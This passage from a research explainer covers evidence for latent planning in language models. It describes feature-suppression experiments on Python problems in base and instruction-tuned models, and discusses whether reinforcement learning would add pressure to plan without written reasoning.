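Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned model solves. Of the 24 they could classify, the model planned on 13 and improvised on 11. In one problem, the model has to arrange digits into the largest possible number. Just before it writes "digits", a feature for "sort" is already active, and the program goes on to call `digits.sort()`. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began with `max_num =` instead and never sorted the digits.

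The base model solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It still planned on many of the planned problems, but sometimes for the wrong token. On the digits problem, it aimed for "max" rather than "sort". On another, which asks for a formula, it had features for both a correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan but does not create the ability to plan.

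The difference between 7 of 13 and 11 of 11 is unlikely to be chance, but it is hard to interpret because the instruction-tuned model solves every problem selected, so only the base model could fail. The problems where the model plans may also simply be harder. Some of the features counted as plans are doubtful too. In the formula problem, the earliest one is in the first layer at the word "find" in the instructions. Suppressing it might interfere with how the model reads the task, rather than remove a plan to write "2".

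The general conclusion still fits the other evidence, since Hanna and Ameisen also found signs of planning in base models, as did Maar and colleagues. Predicting text seems to be enough to produce some latent planning, which further training can strengthen or redirect.

### Would reinforcement learning add pressure?

Hanna and Ameisen expect reinforcement learning to add pressure to plan, and Nainani and colleagues suggest the same. The reasoning is that the reward depends on the whole response, just as the DRC's reward depends on the whole level. The model also continues from its own words, so it isn't given the correct first step. On the star graph, a model that chose the wrong branch would fail.

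A direct test of this expectation would compare one model before and after reinforcement learning, measuring how well each version prepares for a later word when it cannot write out its reasoning. A control copy would receive ordinary next-token training on the successful responses from the reinforcement learning run. If only the rewarded model improved, the reward would be the likely cause. Comparing base and instruction-tuned models doesn't test the expectation, because they can differ in several kinds of further training.

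Rewarding a language model for its final answer may have only a small effect on planning, because that reward may be as hard to learn from as the first node of the star graph. The model learns whether it chose the right branch, but not which backward steps would have found it. By contrast, the DRC received a reward for each box and trained on many levels of varying difficulty, which may have let it learn short plans before long ones.

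Second, a language model that can write a chain of thought can earn the reward by planning in text. Reinforcement learning can teach it to write out its options and compare them, which the DRC could not do. That could leave latent planning unchanged or even make it less necessary. The pressure to plan latently should be strongest when the reward depends on a distant outcome and the model has to answer without writing its reasoning first.
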